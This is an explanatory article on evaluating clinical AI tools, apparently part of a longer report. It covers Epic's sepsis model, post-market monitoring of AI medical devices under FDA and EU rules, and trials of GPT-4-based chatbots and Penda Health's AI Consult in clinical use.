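A model that recalculates every 15 minutes produces hundreds of scores during a long stay. Researchers can judge it once per stay, usually by the highest score, or judge each score separately by whether sepsis soon follows. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) used both methods to evaluate the model's second version on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. Staff could not see the scores, so the alerts did not affect treatment.

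| | Each stay counted once | Each prediction counted |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Positive predictive value | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts per true alert | 6 | 24 |

An invented example shows how both AUCs can be right. Eight patients get a score every eight hours, and a score of 25 or more triggers an alert. Only one, Anna, develops sepsis, shortly after her fifth score.

| Patient | Scores in order | Sepsis |
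|---|---|---|
| Anna | 40, 33, 36, 34, 30 | Within 8 hours of the last score |
| Ben | 35, 28, 12 | No |
| Six others | One score each: 15, 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 | No |

Tuttle's method counts each stay once. It uses Anna's highest score in the eight hours before sepsis, which is 30, and every other patient's highest score from the whole stay. Anna scores higher than six of the other seven patients, so the AUC is 6 ÷ 7, or 0.86. Anna and Ben both trigger alerts, so there is one false alert for one true alert.

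We now count every score. Only Anna's last score falls within the eight hours before sepsis, so the other 13 should all be lower. Eight are, but Anna's four earlier scores and Ben's 35 are higher, so the AUC is 8 ÷ 13, or 0.62. There are now six false alerts and one true alert, and four of the false alerts are for Anna.

Counting by stay leaves out those four alerts, though nurses would have had to deal with them. It also gives the model credit for ranking Anna above six people who left after a single score. At the Boston hospitals, the typical stay lasted under 5 hours for patients without sepsis and nearly 7 days for those with it, so most patients without sepsis had little time to set off a false alert.

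But counting each prediction separately can be too harsh. Anna's first alert came more than a day before sepsis, and a nurse who watched her closely from then on might have caught the sepsis sooner. A hospital should give more weight to the results by stay if it wants a list of patients to watch, but it needs the results by prediction if it expects a doctor to come to the bedside at every alert.

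The AUC of 0.62 is also lower than what other teams found when they counted predictions. Wong and colleagues report 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis in the next 12 hours. The Boston hospitals had not retrained the model on their own patients, which may have reduced its accuracy. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated the AUC separately for each hour of the stay and averaged the results. Giving higher scores soon after arrival, when most sepsis begins, can raise a model's pooled AUC but doesn't help it distinguish between two patients who arrived at the same time.

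Wong and colleagues recommend temporarily silencing repeat alerts to reduce the burden on staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the AUC fell to 0.53, little better than guessing, because early false alerts had suppressed later ones closer to sepsis. In practice, the harm depends on how staff respond to the first alert. They may not need the later one if they keep watching the patient, but if they dismiss the first, they will miss the warning closer to sepsis.

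### Alerts during the COVID-19 pandemic

The model's alerts rose sharply in spring 2020, although nobody had changed the software. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts in the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with alerts in the third week after it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 |
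| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The number of patients fell by 35% because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left a sicker group in the beds. The cancellations can't explain the whole rise in alerts. If all the missing patients had been ones without alerts, the same 953 daily alerts would have covered 14% of those remaining. The other 410 daily alerts came from patients who were new or had become sicker.

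Nurses at the University of Michigan complained about the number of alerts, and the hospital switched them off in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. The chair of the committee responsible co-wrote a letter about the decision, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021). The letter calls the alerts spurious and says the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Before 2020, fever in a hospital patient was a better sign of bacterial infection.

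The alert counts don't show that the model had become less accurate, because the study of the 24 hospitals did not check which patients had sepsis. Many of the new alerts may have been correct, since COVID-19 can itself cause sepsis. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023) found in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality* that it did so in 28% of infected inpatients at five Massachusetts hospitals between 2020 and 2022. Kamran and colleagues also cite research in which the model ranked patients with and without COVID-19 about equally well, despite a large difference in alerts.

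Switching the alerts off was still reasonable. Hospitals had designed their response to an alert around bacterial sepsis, and antibiotics don't treat a virus. Staff were short of time, and evidence from 2018 and 2019 suggests the alerts rarely identified a patient whose treatment was late. Michigan noticed the problem because it was sudden and annoyed people. A fall in scores would have been easier to miss, as with the mammography programs.

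### Effects on treatment and deaths

Accuracy studies can't show whether an alert helps patients, because an accurate alert does no good if doctors already know what it reports, and a mediocre one may help if it makes them take a second look. Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure deaths, and Dutta and colleagues know of only one study suggesting that Epic's model improved patients' outcomes. That study, by Cull and colleagues (2023), compared the periods before and after one hospital introduced an alert and found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis afterward.

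Dutta and colleagues doubt this result, because the study identified sepsis from billing codes and the alert may have led staff to diagnose milder cases. The extra diagnoses alone could produce a large fall in mortality. Suppose 24 of 100 patients diagnosed with sepsis die in the first year. In the second year, staff also diagnose 50 mild cases that they would previously have recorded as ordinary infections, all of whom survive. Mortality drops from 24% to 16%, and the odds of death fall by 40%, but the same number of people have died.

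*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025), a study of children's emergency care, shows a similar pattern. After two departments introduced an alert, children with sepsis received intravenous fluids about 17 minutes sooner and antibiotics about 10 minutes sooner, though the change for antibiotics could be due to chance. The share of children with sepsis who died within 30 days fell from 6.1% (45 of 741) to 4.7% (52 of 1,114), but this could also be due to chance. Meanwhile, the share of visits with a sepsis diagnosis rose from 0.28% to 0.34%. Per 100,000 visits, deaths among children with sepsis barely changed, from about 17 to 16.

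The evidence for sepsis alerts in general is more encouraging. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with an alert (95% confidence interval 9% to 29%). These studies cover many kinds of alert, so the result doesn't show that any one product works. Hospitals also often introduce an alert together with staff training and new treatment routines, which could save lives without it. For Epic's first version, Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues that found no improvement in how quickly patients with sepsis received antibiotics.

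A hospital could test the benefit directly by calculating scores for all patients but showing alerts for only a random half. Counting deaths among all patients would avoid the problem of extra diagnoses, but many patients would be needed. In the four health systems, 1,631 patients died in hospital, 755 of them with sepsis. If alerts prevented a tenth of the deaths with sepsis, a trial would need about a million encounters in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing only patients whose score reaches the cut-off would take far fewer. It would also avoid the problem of extra diagnoses, because the model would select patients in the same way in both groups, before an alert could affect any diagnosis.

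## How diagnostic software is monitored after approval

Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts after nurses complained, and the first large study of CAD and cancer outcomes came nine years after the FDA approved the software. Post-deployment monitoring, the systematic measurement of a tool's performance and effects after release, is meant to find such problems routinely. Regulators, makers and hospitals monitor tools in several ways, each of which misses some kinds of failure.

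### Adverse-event reports

American manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and about malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. Hospitals and importers have reporting duties too. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) searched MAUDE for 823 AI devices and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, an average of just over one per device.

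Two types of product, a machine that identifies bacteria and a home blood-glucose meter, account for 63% of those reports. (The paper also says that fewer than five devices account for over 98%, but in its breakdown the four largest product types make up only 82%.) A high count doesn't prove that a product is bad, since its maker may be more diligent about reporting. None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, and 32% gave no date, compared with 22% of reports on medical devices in general.

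The report categories can also be misleading. Both reports filed as deaths concerned users of the glucose meter, but neither attributed the death to the meter. Another report, filed as an injury, described a heart analysis that wrongly cleared a patient. The maker traced that mistake to a human analyst.

Nobody can turn a count of reports into a rate without knowing how often doctors use the device. Aaj TV's *AI-enhanced medical device faces scrutiny after injury reports* (2026) gives Reuters' figures for TruDi, a system that guides surgeons during sinus operations. The FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years before the maker added AI, and of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events afterwards. Reports rose from about 3 a year to about 25. If surgeons also used the system nine times as often, the rate of reports per operation hardly changed.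 The system's current owner says in Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong.

Many failures of diagnostic software never produce a reportable event. Babic and colleagues give the example of a program that reports an 80% chance of disease in a patient who turns out to be healthy. That isn't a malfunction, because one in five patients with that score should be healthy. If the program gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, its estimates are badly wrong, but no single patient's record shows this. Doctors who find a tool useless and ignore it have no reason to file a report. The extra call-backs that Fenton and colleagues found with CAD would not have led to reports either, since each was an ordinary event in a screening clinic.

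### Device recalls

A device recall is a maker's correction or removal of a product, and for software it may be just a patch. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records. They found 182 recall events affecting 60 devices, and 109 of the events concerned diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recall events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the figure for all devices cleared through the same route, 510(k), which does not require a maker to test the device on new patients.

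*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 43 of 903 devices were recalled, a median of 458 days after approval. For 22 of the 43, the researchers found no matching report in MAUDE or among the safety notices that makers had issued in 18 European countries. Someone who watched only those sources would have had no warning of at least half the recalls, and possibly more, because some of the matching reports may have come after the recall.

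Recall counts can miss faults that makers did not acknowledge. Makers recalled 2.1% of software-only products and 12.1% of those that combined software with hardware. Software may be more dependable than hardware, but makers can also fix it with an ordinary update, which Lee and colleagues counted only if the maker had labelled it a recall. Updates are common. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices had changed software version, though an update doesn't necessarily mean that anything was wrong.

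Both recall studies also start from FDA's list of AI devices. FDA says in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* that the list is not comprehensive, because staff find devices mainly by searching device summaries for AI-related terms. Many of the listed devices are recent, so the studies could not have captured the gradual drift that Rotalinti and colleagues expect to take five to ten years.

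### Registries, corrections and local audits

Outcome registries, such as the cancer registries used in the CAD studies, are the best source of data on cancers that both the program and the radiologist missed. Researchers must link these registries to records of which program, and ideally which version, analyzed each image. Few other conditions have registries as complete as those for cancer.

Clinicians' corrections, such as edited ECG reports, are easy to collect but hard to interpret without a local audit. In such an audit, experts regularly reread a random sample of cases without seeing the program's answers. If two cardiologists each spent a minute per ECG, rereading 1,000 ECGs would take about 33 hours of their combined time.

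Audits work much less well when misses are rare. The mammogram program in the opening example clears about 916 of every 1,000 women, and only about one of those cleared has cancer. Radiologists would have to reread thousands of cleared mammograms to find a handful of misses, and they would also miss some of those cancers. Sampling more heavily from scores just below the cut-off helps, if the hospital corrects for the oversampling when it calculates the result.

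An audit also has to use a measure that can detect the decline. Guan and colleagues describe research that followed seven models for predicting acute kidney injury over nine years. The models continued to rank patients by risk about as well as before, but their calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk, got worse. A model might still rank the highest-risk patients first while giving a 10% risk to a group in which 20% now develop the condition. A hospital that audited only the AUC, which measures ranking, would have missed the worsening calibration.

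### Statistical tests on inputs and outputs

Software can automatically compare this month's patients or scores with last year's, without waiting for a diagnosis. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) propose testing separately whether the data have changed and whether performance has fallen by more than a margin, chosen in advance, that would matter to patients. Hospitals tend to treat these as one question. Under the proposal, a significant change in the data triggers a test of performance, and a fall in performance triggers a search for the groups of patients affected.

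It is important to distinguish a change in inputs from a loss of accuracy, because the first doesn't prove the second. If a clinic starts inviting younger women, its patients' ages will shift, but the software may read their mammograms just as well. With enough patients, even a trivial shift is statistically significant. Suppose a screening programme compares two groups of 164,000 women each, whose ages have a standard deviation of 8 years. A difference of five weeks in average age would be very unlikely to arise by chance, but it would have no medical importance.

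A change in diagnostic criteria, such as a lower blood-sugar threshold for diabetes, can also make some of the software's answers wrong while the inputs stay the same. Dolin and colleagues include a test for such changes, but it requires confirmed diagnoses, which they say are often late, costly or unavailable.

Checks on outputs are most useful for detecting sudden changes. Kelly's team in London took about two weeks to see that Google's mammography program was flagging too many women and reset its cut-offs. But a hospital that runs many such checks will get false alarms. If it makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one alarm is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Dolin and colleagues point to statistical methods that limit false alarms when many checks run at once.

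### When confirmed outcomes mislead

Recent results tend to look too good because missed cases take time to be diagnosed. Suppose a clinic finds 87 of 100 cancers at screening, and the other 13 are diagnosed evenly over the following 12 months. After three months, only about 3 of the 13 are known, so sensitivity appears to be 96%. The next year, the clinic finds only 82 of 100. Three months later, about 4 or 5 of the 18 missed cancers have been diagnosed, and sensitivity appears to be 95%. If the clinic compares that with the previous year's final 87%, it will report an improvement when sensitivity has fallen by 5 points. A fair comparison requires the same length of follow-up for both years.

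Successful treatment can also make a model look less accurate than it is. Suppose 100 patients set off a sepsis alert, and 20 of them would develop sepsis without treatment. Staff respond quickly and prevent it in 10. The records now show sepsis in only 10 of the 100, so the alert's positive predictive value appears to be 10% instead of 20%. If the model also missed 10 patients who developed sepsis, its measured sensitivity drops from 67% (20 of 30) to 50% (10 of 20). Both measures fall further as staff prevent more cases. Retraining the model on these records would teach it that patients like the 10 whom staff treated successfully are at low risk.

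An alert can also cause the opposite error by prompting the tests and treatment that the hospital later uses to define sepsis. Hiding alerts for a random share of patients would solve both problems, but the hospital would have to justify withholding a warning that might help. Running a new version silently for a few weeks before staff see its output is easier to justify, though it can't show how staff will respond.

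### How many cases a comparison needs

Even with perfect follow-up, one clinic may have too few cases to detect a serious decline. Suppose a screening programme wants to know whether sensitivity has fallen from 87% to 82%. It accepts a 5% risk of declaring a change when there is none, and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size if it is real. The number of cancers needed in each period is approximately

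n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two sensitivities, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. The calculation is 7.84 × (0.1131 + 0.1476) ÷ 0.0025, or about 820 cancers. At 5 cancers per 1,000 women, that takes about 164,000 screenings in each period. The table applies the same formula to other changes in sensitivity for a clinic that screens 20,000 women a year.

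| Change to detect | Needed in each period | Time for one clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Share of women flagged rises from 8% to 10% | 3,200 women | 2 months |
| Sensitivity falls from 87% to 77% | 230 cancers (46,000 women) | 2.3 years |
| Sensitivity falls from 87% to 82% | 820 cancers (164,000 women) | 8 years |
| Sensitivity falls from 87% to 84.5% | 3,060 cancers (612,000 women) | 31 years |

Detecting a fall in sensitivity half as large takes roughly four times as many cases. A clinic can notice a rise in flags within a couple of months, but it would probably replace its software before it had enough cases to confirm a 5-point loss of sensitivity. The 12 German sites in the PRAIM study together screened enough women to test for a loss of that size about every seven months.

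To check only whether an update has changed the software, a maker can use far fewer cases by running both versions on the same stored images, as Larsen and colleagues did. That comparison doesn't account for new scanners, new patients or the radiologist.

### What American rules require

The FDA's reporting rules cover harmful events and dangerous malfunctions, but they do not require every manufacturer to measure its software's sensitivity in routine use. The FDA can ask for a study of a particular product, as it did with ImageChecker.

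Makers normally need FDA's agreement before they make a significant change to an approved device. A predetermined change control plan lets them get that agreement in advance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a maker can then make the planned changes without a further application, as long as the device remains safe and effective. For example, the maker of software that reads mammograms might plan to retrain it on images from a new scanner, and specify a test and the minimum sensitivity the new version must reach on it. If the test uses a fixed collection of images, passing it shows only that the new version is accurate enough on those images.

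FDA issued guidance on these plans for AI devices on 18 August 2025. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) advises makers to include monitoring in the plan and to make changes exactly as the plan describes. But the guidance is only a recommendation. Another law firm, Knobbe Martens, quotes FDA's statement that guidance documents create no legally enforceable responsibilities.

FDA has had broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life, including monitoring after release, in draft since January 2025. MedTech Dive reported in April 2026 that the agency's device centre still planned to finalise it. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, lists AI among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

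On 30 September 2025, FDA also requested public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, according to Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). In the request, *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025), FDA asked about methods already in wide clinical use, what should trigger a closer look at a device, how to divide the work between experts and automated checks, and what obstacles monitoring faced. Comments closed on 1 December 2025, and FDA said that it was not proposing any policy.

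FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on 18 August 2026 about devices that use generative AI, including their monitoring after release. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, an article from a society of regulatory professionals. On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026), a patient safety nonprofit, announced that FDA had awarded it a contract to monitor how AI devices perform in use. Neither the paper nor the contract requires makers or hospitals to measure anything.

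### What European rules require

The European Union makes more of this monitoring a legal duty. Its Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 26 May 2021, requires makers to actively collect and analyse data on a device throughout its life. Most diagnostic software falls into class IIa or higher. Makers must update a safety report at least every two years for class IIa and every year for the classes above it. They have 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if someone may have died because of it, and 2 if it threatens public health. They must also report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents if it could change the balance of benefit and risk. Reporting such increases comes closer than single case reports to catching the problems that Babic and colleagues describe, but it still depends on someone recognising each incident.

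The EU's AI Act also requires makers of high-risk AI to plan and carry out performance monitoring. Organisations that use such systems, including hospitals, must monitor how they operate and inform the maker of risks. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, these duties were due to apply in August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028, according to a July 2026 report in The National Law Review.

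### Who should do the monitoring

Makers know their software best and can compare many hospitals, but they rarely see what later happened to the patients, and a bad result hurts their sales. Babic and colleagues propose that makers report to FDA every quarter on significant changes in training data or conditions of use, but concede that conditions can change without the maker knowing. Lee and colleagues suggest that clearances expire unless the maker supplies confirming evidence. Few makers seem to have prepared to monitor their software after release. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of AI health tools registered with FDA had a plan to do so.

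In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports judging a device's risk by how independently it acts and how much a wrong output matters. It warns that badly designed rules could discourage investment and delay patients' access to useful tools.

Hospitals have the patients' records and can see how staff use a tool, but auditing many tools takes a lot of time. A hospital that audited 20 AI tools every quarter, at 33 hours an audit, would need more than 2,600 hours of specialists' time a year, which is more than one full-time post. In a 2023 survey that Nong and colleagues reported in Health Affairs (2025), 65% of US hospitals used predictive models, and 61% of those had evaluated the models' accuracy on their own data. The survey question did not separate a single check before launch from repeated monitoring,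 so the share that would notice drift is probably lower.

A shared registry makes up for the small number of cases at each clinic, but it can hide a failure at one site. Suppose ten clinics of equal size pool their results, and a new scanner causes sensitivity at one of them to fall from 87% to 57%. The pooled figure would drop only to 84%, and the registry would need about two years of cases to confirm the change. The affected clinic could confirm its own 30-point fall with about 30 cancers, or four months of screening, plus time for follow-up. But a registry would detect a smaller decline at every site much faster than a single clinic could, so a good system would monitor both pooled and individual clinic results.

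The regulator could require both makers and hospitals to contribute to such a registry, but neither can require the other to. For now, American efforts rely on volunteers. In August 2026 ECRI (2026) extended its voluntary problem-reporting network to AI errors, and the reports will probably have the same gaps as those in MAUDE. In November ECRI was still looking for hospitals to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in use, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). In the same article, ECRI's Marcus Schabacker urges hospitals to decide when they buy a device how they will detect failures and who has authority to take it offline. Michigan already had a committee responsible for its sepsis alerts when the pandemic began, and could switch them off within weeks.

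## General-purpose chatbots in medical use

A mammography program or a sepsis alert does one job, while a chatbot such as ChatGPT writes answers to almost any question, including medical ones. It runs on a large language model, which learns to do this from vast amounts of text. Test results are harder to apply to actual use for a chatbot than for a mammography program, which gets the same images whoever runs it. The chatbot's input depends on what the user types, and the user then has to judge a written answer.

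### Doctors with and without GPT-4

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 American doctors to diagnose written cases with either their usual reference sources or those sources plus ChatGPT running GPT-4 (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). The six cases came from real patients and had never been published, so the model could not have learned the answers in training. Doctors had an hour to finish as many as they could.

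For each case, a doctor listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders marked the whole answer without knowing which group the doctor was in. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). The researchers also ran GPT-4 alone on each case three times, and its median score was 92%.

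That 92% is a score for written answers, not the share of diagnoses GPT-4 got right. A model that fills in every box at length may earn points that a doctor short of time misses. GPT-4 scored 16 points higher than doctors working without it, but this estimate was imprecise, with an interval from 2 to 30. Clinicians had already summarised each patient's history, examination and test results, so GPT-4 did not have to get this information by asking for it.

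Even so, the doctors who could use the model scored far below it. Two explanations have been proposed, neither of which the trial tested. The first, from Goh and colleagues, is that the doctors may not have known how to question the model. The researchers had refined their own instructions to it over several attempts, while the doctors got no training, and only 8 of the 50 in the trial used such a chatbot every week. The second, from *Augmentation or erosion*, is that checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one, whereas a radiologist can check a mark on an image by looking at the spot.

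Later trials found more benefit from the chatbot. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors decided what to do for patients in written cases, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial of 60 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026) gives the gain as 27.5 percentage points and attributes it to the course. But since every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show how much it contributed. The doctors and setting also differed from those in Goh's trial, so training is only one possible reason for the better result.

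Other teams have changed the tool instead of training doctors to use it. *From Tool to Teammate* tested a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate on the diagnosis. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, from September 2026, tested an assistant that makes suggestions while the doctor is still talking to the patient, and reports a sign of over-reliance. *Augmentation or erosion* calls Goh's trial the only randomised one on open-ended diagnosis, but these studies show that it no longer is. Goh's trial remains good evidence that untrained doctors benefited little from GPT-4 in 2023.

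### Members of the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 1,298 people in the UK between August and October 2024 (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026). Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They had to choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

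Three groups used chatbots, each with a different model. The fourth group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone: right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Model alone: named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned a relevant condition to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

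Users in each of the three chatbot groups named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of their answers. The odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high in the group without a chatbot, which implies a rate of at most about 48%. All four groups chose the right action about equally often, in 43% of answers overall.

On average, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when they got the full scenario, but in only 69% of conversations with users. Users included one in their final answer at most 34.5% of the time. The second drop was larger, and it came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition.

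The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of the suggestions were right. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 39% were right, so users did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. It would be unfair to blame them for ignoring good advice, because the right suggestions were mixed with wrong ones and users had little to tell them apart.

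The researchers also read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those. The model itself caused some failures. When two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, it told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

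Exam questions and simulated patients, two common ways of testing chatbots before release, would not have predicted these results. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about conditions for which their users scored below 20%. When the team had another language model play the user, the simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, and they did poorly on different scenarios than real people did.

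Bean and colleagues' experiment doesn't measure performance in the field either, because the participants weren't ill and were paid £2.25 to take part. Someone in real pain can describe it first-hand and has more reason to keep asking questions, but may also be too frightened to think clearly.

### An AI assistant in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs on GPT-4o. It avoids some of the problems above because nobody has to ask it anything. Whenever the clinician finishes a section of the patient's record, the model checks the notes and returns a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge but can overrule.

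*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool's rollout between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave about half of 106 clinicians access, and the study covers nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 doctors who knew nothing about the tool reviewed the records of 5,666 visits for errors. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, with patients' outcomes as the main measure.

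| Measure | Source | With the tool | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic errors (rollout) | Reviewers reading records | about 29% | about 35% |
| Treatment errors (rollout) | Reviewers reading records | about 49% | about 57% |
| Not feeling better after 8 days (rollout) | Patients, by telephone | 3.8% | 4.3% |
| Treatment failure within 14 days (trial) | Experts, from follow-up calls | 2.2% | 2.0% |

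The error rates in the first two rows follow from the reductions Korom and colleagues report, 16% for diagnosis and 13% for treatment. Those reductions are unlikely to be due to chance, but the differences in the last two rows could easily be.

Reviewers found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without the tool, yet fewer than one patient in 20 still felt unwell a week later. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover even if their treatment isn't ideal, so a better tool can do little to improve their recovery. The reviewers also counted failings such as missing advice, which may matter even if they don't change how a patient feels a week later.

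The reviewers' verdicts also have a weakness, because they were based on the notes alone. By the end, clinicians with the tool wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for those without it, so some of the improvement may be better record-keeping. The largest reduction, 32%, was in history-taking errors, and a clinician who asked about a detail but didn't write it down would appear to have missed it. Reviewers also agreed only modestly on which visits contained an error. Their disagreement probably didn't create the difference between the groups, since they didn't know which clinicians had the tool, and random disagreement tends to hide a real effect.

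Patients' reports can mislead too. Patients whose clinician gave them inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who got only appropriate medicine (12.3%). Some people who don't get the antibiotic they wanted will look for it at another clinic, so better prescribing could make this outcome worse.

### Getting clinicians to use it

The tool had little effect at first. An earlier version, which clinicians had to open with a click, had reached only about 60% of visits. In the first weeks of the new version, clinicians with the tool left a red warning unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same rate as colleagues for whom the model ran without showing its warnings.

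Penda then changed both the software and the way its clinics used it. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Managers coached clinicians to write their notes during the visit, because some had been sending patients to collect medicine before recording the prescription. Respected colleagues promoted the tool at each clinic. Penda also tracked how often each clinician left warnings unresolved and showed clinicians how they ranked against their peers.

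Unresolved warnings fell to 20% of visits with the tool and stayed at 40% without it. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4.3% in the first month to 12.7% afterwards, although the uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap. These results reflect both the tool and a management campaign, so a hospital that only installed the software might get results closer to those of the first month.

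Clinicians who are ranked by the model's warnings may learn to write notes that avoid them. The measured drop in treatment errors was larger, at 19% to 22%, when OpenAI's models graded the visits instead of doctors. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this could happen if clinicians had learned to write what a model rates highly. Such adaptation could also explain why the share of visits in which the model's first check was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool. The fall suggests that they were learning rather than losing skills, but only a test of their unaided decisions could confirm this.

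A warning also can't help if the clinician doesn't see it or act on it. During the rollout, a baby with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen died after the model had issued several red warnings recommending oxygen. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them. In the group without the tool, the model ran silently, with its output hidden from clinicians. A young adult with chest pain in that group died after the model had flagged that the patient needed closer examination.

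### The randomised trial of patients' outcomes

Agweyu and colleagues counted a treatment failure if a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. They counted 102 failures among 4,693 patients with the tool and 94 among 4,654 without it. But after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

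The raw and adjusted results can point in opposite directions because patients with and without the tool were distributed differently across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients with the tool but 9% of those without it. In a made-up example, the tool cuts failures from 3% to 2.4% at one clinic and from 1% to 0.8% at another. Suppose 3,000 of the 4,000 patients with the tool attend the first clinic, compared with 1,000 of the 4,000 without it, and the rest attend the second. There are then 80 failures with the tool and 60 without it, so the tool looks harmful overall although it helps at both clinics. The adjusted figure is the better guide, but it is still compatible with no benefit.

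The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. The result makes an effect that large unlikely, but a smaller one is still possible. The data are consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more.

Reviewers again preferred the records of clinicians who had the tool, and were more likely to find their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. More specific checks of antibiotic prescriptions, malaria prescriptions and care for high blood pressure found no clear difference, though some covered few patients. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports the reviewers' finding in its headline and the lack of a significant change for patients below it.

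Underuse may have weakened the effect. The trial added no incentives to use the tool. Experts considered the advice safe and appropriate in 92% of 1,000 red warnings, but clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of them and partly in 57.3%. The trial also began four days after the rollout ended, in largely the same clinics, so some clinicians in the comparison group had probably used the tool for weeks and may have kept what they learned.

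Two weeks is also too short to capture some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who heard an unusual sound in a baby's heart and credits the tool with prompting a referral to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The officer says that without the tool the child "would have just gone home". A child like that might well have seemed fine two weeks later.

### When the advice is wrong

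Experts who reviewed red warnings at Penda rated the advice in about 4% of them as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. *Augmentation or erosion* cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert. Fluent language may therefore be only part of why wrong advice misleads doctors.

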